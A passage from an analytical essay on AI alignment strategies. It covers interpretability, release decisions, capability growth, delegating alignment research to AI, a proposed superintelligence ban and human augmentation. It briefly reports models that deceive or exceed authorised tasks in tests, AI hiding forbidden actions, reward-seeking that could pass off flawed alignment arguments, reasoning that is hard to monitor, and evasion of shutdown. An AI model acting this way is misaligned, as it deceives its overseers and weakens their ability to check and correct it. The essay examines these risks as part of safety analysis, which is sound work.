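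The two best-known corporate interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had turned to problems where it could measure progress by experiment (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses interpretability tools to monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

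These tools are also becoming more necessary. Developers have relied partly on reading the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Kosoy's demand to detect any unintended motive may be stricter than an incrementalist needs for a weak system, whose mistakes people can survive, but it seems about right for one strong enough to run an AI defense system. The tools are far from meeting that standard.

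### Do companies care only whether a model sells?

Kosoy wrote in 2023 that, as far as anyone could tell, AI companies just followed the economic criterion. They patched problems as well as they could and kept increasing capabilities, although they had no general solution to false answers or to "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. On this view, the companies weren't really incrementalists, because they started the next round before solving the problems from the previous one.

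Some decisions in 2026 fit that description less well. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The tests reportedly found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is how the fourth step of the loop is meant to work. But customers also don't want a deceptive assistant that exceeds its instructions, so a company following the economic criterion might have shelved the release too.

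Anthropic's training delay is better evidence against Kosoy, because Amodei says that no incident prompted it and the company gave up time in a close race. Commercial motives could still have played a part, since Amodei himself thinks a reputation for responsible behaviour attracts staff and sometimes customers. If he is right, a company could be careful and pursue profit at the same time.

The delay may not achieve much, since Anthropic's other research continues. The AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though its model probably understates the effect slightly. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capability research. If Anthropic kept this up, the forecasters expect that full automation of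 AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

Calendar time isn't the only measure, because six weeks of better security could prevent a theft that would do far more harm than losing those weeks. "Just follow the economic criterion" now seems too strong, but Kosoy's complaint that companies add capabilities before solving known problems still holds. Lindsey says the interpretability team changed its priorities partly because AI systems had attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

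### What if progress is not smooth?

Kosoy expects AI capabilities to advance unpredictably, which could disrupt the step-by-step process in two ways. A new design could make existing alignment methods useless, and developers would then have to look for new ones while the design was at risk of leaking. A sudden gain in capability could also open a gap between the strongest AI and the strongest aligned AI. A gap large enough for the unaligned AI to overpower everyone would be catastrophic. A smaller gap would still let careless developers build on any leak while careful ones tried to catch up.

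In the review of Christiano's reply, Kosoy gives a mathematical reason to expect a sharp change. Christiano modelled AI progress with the equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*², where *x* is the level of capability, so growth speeds up as better AI helps to build better AI. The solution is a hyperbola, which rises smoothly but reaches infinity at a finite time. (Real AI would hit some limit first, so the model stops applying near that point.) Kosoy suggests taking the larger of two hyperbolas. One represents AI that helps research in ordinary ways, for example by writing tools. The other represents AI designed specifically for self-improvement, which starts out worse but improves faster.

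With made-up numbers, let the old approach follow 1/(10 − *t*) and the new one 1/(20 − 4*t*), with time in arbitrary units:

| Time | Old approach | New approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 4.9 | 0.20 | 2.50 |

The new approach overtakes the old when 10 − *t* = 20 − 4*t*, at *t* ≈ 3.3. Capability then grows at a rate of 4*x*² instead of *x*², so growth quadruples at that moment, although capability itself doesn't jump. The curve now reaches infinity at *t* = 5 instead of *t* = 10. A developer who had carefully fitted the old curve would have expected 6.7 more units of time but would have only 1.7.

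Christiano doesn't expect such an abrupt change, because he thinks AI will gradually get better at improving itself by doing research much as humans do. One commenter on the review suggested that progress would be smooth while hardware and investment determined its speed, then jump within months once AI could do research on its own.

The recent data look more like a smooth acceleration than a jump. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's analysis, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including all developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but is very unsure.

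How steady progress looks also depends on which models people can see. From public models alone, progress could look steady apart from a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With the company's unreleased models included, it looks like a continuing acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is about four months' progress at the earlier rate of 14 points a year, which is a noticeable step but hardly a break from the earlier trend.

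These figures can't rule out Kosoy's model, which predicts a sudden change in the *rate* of progress without a jump in its level. They don't confirm it either, since a single hyperbola also speeds up, and the index may not measure the same thing as *x*. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suggests instead that companies may be getting a temporary boost from expanding new training methods that started small, since progress on the index had already nearly doubled in 2024, before AI gave researchers much help.

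Smooth acceleration fits Christiano's forecast better than Kosoy's, but it is still a problem for incrementalists unless alignment research speeds up too. If capabilities advance twice as fast, developers have half as long to align each new level.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

Many people hope that AI will provide that extra speed. Kosoy counts delegating alignment research to AI as a strategy, and companies usually pursue it within the incrementalist loop, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. In an October 2025 interview with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the podcast host Wiblin described this as the safety plan of every major AI company.

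Cotra defended the basic idea. She argued that cars helped the police as well as criminals, and that nobody would try to stop hackers without using computers. She hoped that early AI systems doing research could manage the risks from their successors, which would do the same for the next generation. But she thought uncontrollable superintelligence might arrive within a year of AI automating AI research. Companies would have to move an enormous amount of AI labour from capabilities to safety in that time, and none had said what share it would move.

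AI could contribute substantial research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's overall progress. Computing power for training also contributes to progress, so better algorithms have to arrive about two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

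Kosoy doubts that AI would help alignment research as much as capability research. In capability research, people can often state the goal precisely, such as a higher benchmark score or a faster program, and so produce training data for an AI that does research. The goal of alignment research may be much harder to state in a form that a computer can score. METR's estimate concerns progress on well-specified tasks, where Kosoy would expect AI to help most.

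Supporters of delegation can answer that people don't need to specify a good alignment idea in advance if they can recognise one when they see it. Kosoy agrees that checking is easier than inventing, and that Yudkowsky fails to acknowledge this, but doubts that checking can be made foolproof. One proposal, factored cognition, divides a task into small pieces that human overseers can check separately. This works for a formal proof, where every step follows fixed rules. But Kosoy argues that a reader may have to learn a new way of thinking about a subject before they can judge a complicated informal argument about it, and they can't learn that from a small piece.

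Reward-seeking makes alignment research even harder to check. If an AI like the late version of o3 did the research, it would aim for whatever its graders approve. This matters less in capability research, where graders can measure whether a program is faster, whatever the AI was aiming for. In alignment research, they might approve a flawed argument because it is persuasive, and discover the flaw only when they rely on the argument to align a stronger AI.

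## Could humanity do without transformative AI, or enhance people first?

Kosoy's other two plans, the Butlerian and transhumanist metastrategies, do without the AI research that incrementalists rely on. In *Dune*, people who have overthrown their thinking machines ban new ones and train gifted humans to do the calculations instead. The Butlerian metastrategy corresponds to the ban, and the transhumanist one corresponds loosely to the training.

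### Stopping for good

A society that postpones TAI indefinitely still needs an AI defense system, and has to build it without TAI's help. Kosoy says in a footnote to *AI Alignment Metastrategy* that this system would have to be preventive. People with a strong aligned AI might be able to disable an unaligned one after it appeared, but those without one would probably fail, so they have to prevent anyone from building an unaligned AI.

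Kosoy's first objection is that such a system would be extremely difficult to create, probably much more difficult than solving alignment. The post gives no argument for this, but one possible argument is that a ban would become harder to enforce as algorithms improve. Suppose that training a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips today and that better algorithms halve the number every year. After ten years it would take about 100. Inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but 100 chips fit into a few cabinets. An indefinite ban would have to cover research on algorithms as well, or become more intrusive every year, and it would have to work in every country.

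The second objection is that even complete success means a future without TAI, which gives up enormous value.

Supporters of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, have a partial reply to both objections. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors compare the bill's prison terms of up to 20 years with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Governments have limited the spread of those weapons for decades without help from AI. This precedent supports a long delay more than a permanent one, because nine countries have nuclear weapons anyway, and a Butlerian system fails the first time anyone builds an unaligned TAI.

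Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, replies to the point about lost value. In a statement quoted by the Associated Press in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Scholz calls an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, and says a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". If Scholz is right, a ban gives up very little, because the current path probably wouldn't have delivered the value of TAI. This is a good argument against the current path, but Kosoy also rejects that path, and is comparing the ban with a future in which researchers have learned to make TAI safe. A ban that lasts only until then would be the first step of the conservative or transhumanist plan rather than a Butlerian ban.

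### Can anyone stop AI research?

Three of the four metastrategies need a halt, because the conservative and transhumanist plans, like the Butlerian one, begin by stopping AI work "as much as possible". A temporary or partial halt helps the conservative and transhumanist plans more, because it gives mathematicians or biologists more time to finish their work. The Butlerian plan has no such work to finish, so all it gains from a halt that eventually fails is the delay.

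The bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, AI that people could easily modify to do so, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules and begun reviewing models. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands.

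This would help the conservative plan start but prevent it from finishing. An aligned AI strong enough to run an AI defense system would very likely count as superintelligence, and the sponsors' summary mentions no exception for safe designs. The transhumanist plan would have the same problem if the augmented people decided to build an aligned AI. Supporters of either plan would be relying on Congress to amend the law later.

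The more immediate difficulty is passing the bill. The Associated Press gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and it has not become law. It would also bind only the United States. Sanders and Casar want the United States to pursue a worldwide ban through international agreements, work with allies, and export controls, so China's position is crucial.

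After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the US and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*Urgent*, 2026, from China's state news agency, Xinhua). According to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts considered such steps important for keeping problems from escalating. In November, after Xi and President Trump met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*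 (2026).

All of these measures are for managing AI that both countries keep building. An incident channel could also help during a halt, because each side would want a way to ask about suspected violations, but neither government has proposed a halt.

President Trump has come close to ruling out a halt. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that AI has some "bad elements" that need careful management, but news outlets differ on what kind of regulation he then said the United States opposes. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as saying "robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes "globalist regulation". The Associated Press also reported the word "globalist". Opposing only "globalist" regulation leaves more room for domestic law, but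 a halt needs rules that apply in other countries too, and in both versions Trump went on to oppose "anything to control and stifle" AI.

His government does use one of the tools that a halt would require. Days before the speech, the Commerce Department issued a licensing rule for advanced chips at data centres in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to keep China from using American-designed processors abroad. The United States is thus already willing to police computing power beyond its borders, but it does so to stay ahead of China, which gives China a reason to hurry. This rule and the brief pauses that some companies have imposed on themselves fall far short of the halt that the three plans call for.

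### "Back off and augment"

Kosoy names Yudkowsky as the advocate of the transhumanist metastrategy, which would halt AI work until augmented people can take it over. Yudkowsky had stated this position a few days earlier, in a comment on Kosoy's review of Christiano's reply. He wrote that researchers can't solve alignment on paper, or by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe and hoping that the good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. He urged humanity to "back off and augment" rather than back off and find a clever theory.

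This directly challenges the conservative plan, which is to develop a clever theory and then test it on weak systems. Kosoy asked how augmented people would solve the problem, and whether they would use anything other than those two methods. Yudkowsky answered that they could solve it however they liked, once they had stopped expecting things to work that sometimes don't. He said he had guesses, but that any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder".

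Several readers found this unsatisfying. One argued that it would harm research on the theory of agents if newcomers had to work out the foundations alone, noting that many twentieth-century physicists could not have derived quantum mechanics but did useful work once they had it. The same reader allowed that Yudkowsky might be withholding dangerous ideas. Another replied that Yudkowsky had already published more than a million words on how to approach such problems. A third asked whether anyone had come to understand his approach by reading all those words, since Kosoy, after years at MIRI, had apparently misread an important part of it. The second reader named Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, as a probable example, but conceded that fewer people had taken up the research than he would have predicted ten years earlier.

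Another commenter said that Yudkowsky had reinvented the AI companies' plan to leave alignment to future intelligences, "except worse", because society accepts much stricter control of AI than of people. The plans are similar in that both hand the problem to minds that don't exist yet and whose work ordinary people would have trouble checking. The main difference is that augmented people would begin with human brains and a human upbringing, while the values of an AI depend on a training process that nobody fully understands.

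For Yudkowsky, augmentation has to produce people who reliably know when a plan is not good enough. That takes judgement, which IQ tests may not measure well, since very intelligent people have often been confident and wrong.

### How much could augmentation add, and how soon?

Kosoy's first objection to the transhumanist plan is that substantially augmenting adults looks harder than solving alignment. Kosoy has a plan for alignment but isn't sure a serious one exists for augmenting adults, though the post links to one possible exception. The comparison somewhat favours Kosoy's own field, because the theory behind Kosoy's plan is also far from finished. But adult gene editing has a very long way to go. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy designed for his particular mutation. They had to correct only one error, in the liver, which is among the easiest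 organs to reach. Differences in intelligence involve thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and a gene editor would have to reach cells throughout the brain. Many of the variants probably act while the brain is developing, so changing them in an adult might do nothing.

Kosoy considers "epilogenics" more tractable, which means choosing or changing a future child's genes for the child's benefit. The form available now is embryo selection, in which parents who use IVF have several embryos tested and pick one with a high genetic score. Companies in the United States already sell such scores for intelligence.

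A rough estimate of the possible gain comes from a simple model in which genes account for half of the variation in IQ and their effects add up. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. About half of the genetic variation occurs among children of the same parents, so a couple's embryos differ with a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the couple's mean, or 11.5 points if the score predicts the genetic differences perfectly. Real scores capture only part of these differences, so the last column uses a correlation of 0.4 between the scores and the genetic differences.

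| Embryos to choose from | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 9.7 points |

Couples rarely have more than a few dozen embryos, so a gain of 15 IQ points would be optimistic. If parents achieved it for a million children, the number with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1,350 to about 22,750, assuming a bell curve. But by the same curve, nearly 11 million of the world's eight billion people are above 145 today, and hardly any of them work on alignment. Recruiting a few thousand of them would be much quicker. Embryo selection could matter for Yudkowsky's purpose only if it produced people beyond the present range, which would take many rounds of selection in the laboratory or editing a great many genes at once. Nobody has shown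 that either is safe in humans.

Then the children have to grow up. An embryo chosen in December 2026 becomes an adult in 2045 and might finish a doctorate around 2055. Kosoy says this will take too long. That is clearly true if superintelligence arrives within a few years, but less clear on Kosoy's own forecast of "multiple decades" before AI poses existential risks. On the shorter forecasts, AI development would have to halt for 20 to 30 years before the augmented people could start work.

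### Would enhanced people be safe?

Kosoy's second objection is that greatly raising people's intelligence could also change their values. Ordinary humans are an aligned starting point, but Kosoy compares the design of the brain to a huge mass of undocumented "spaghetti code". The changes in values could be important and hard to detect, partly because the augmented people would have a motive to hide them, so humanity might hand the future to "superintelligent psychopaths".

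One commenter on *AI Alignment Metastrategy* thought this conceded too much, because humans are not aligned to begin with. Stalin's aims, for example, were certainly not those of the Soviet public. People of similar ability can cooperate without being selfless, because they pay one another and have police as a backup. This breaks down once some people are far more capable than everyone else, including the police. Enhanced people would also have full human rights, so nobody could confine them as developers can confine an AI. The commenter expected ties of friendship and family to hold for a generation or so, after which the enhanced would out-compete the rest.

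Another commenter replied that embryo selection would add about one standard deviation, and saw no sign that a difference of that size makes people treat others badly. The first commenter agreed, and expected serious trouble only from people roughly twice as intelligent as the average detective (an IQ of 200 to 250, by their estimate), who could reliably get away with crimes. They admitted that they were extrapolating from other kinds of power, such as political office. Better evidence is unlikely, since on a bell curve only about one person in 780 billion is seven standard deviations above the mean. The two eventually agreed that augmentation would carry little danger if it didn't shift people's values and either stayed within a few standard deviations or came slowly enough to spread through the population.

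That proviso is Kosoy's objection again, and how serious it is depends on the method. Embryo selection picks a child whom the parents could have had anyway, so a drastic change of character is unlikely. Heavy editing could produce combinations of genes that no human has ever had. Unfortunately, embryo selection, the safer method, produces only small gains. An increase of two or three standard deviations might be safe and useful, but nobody knows whether it would be enough to solve alignment.

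### The law, and doing both

The third objection is legal. Kosoy thinks the necessary experiments on humans are illegal in most countries, and that legalising them would be a major challenge, especially under a time limit. This too applies mainly to the ambitious methods. Embryo selection is legal in the United States, but in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for editing embryos that became the first gene-edited children. The objection adds to the plan's difficulties but isn't the main one, because stopping AI research, which the plan also requires, would be much harder politically than changing the rules for medical trials.

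Despite all three objections, Kosoy sees one clear advantage over incrementalism: augmentation doesn't make AI more capable. Kosoy therefore suggests pursuing augmentation in parallel with the conservative plan, provided that augmented people are safe. The two would compete for little except money. If the theory were still unfinished when the first augmented people grew up, they could take it over or explain why it couldn't work.
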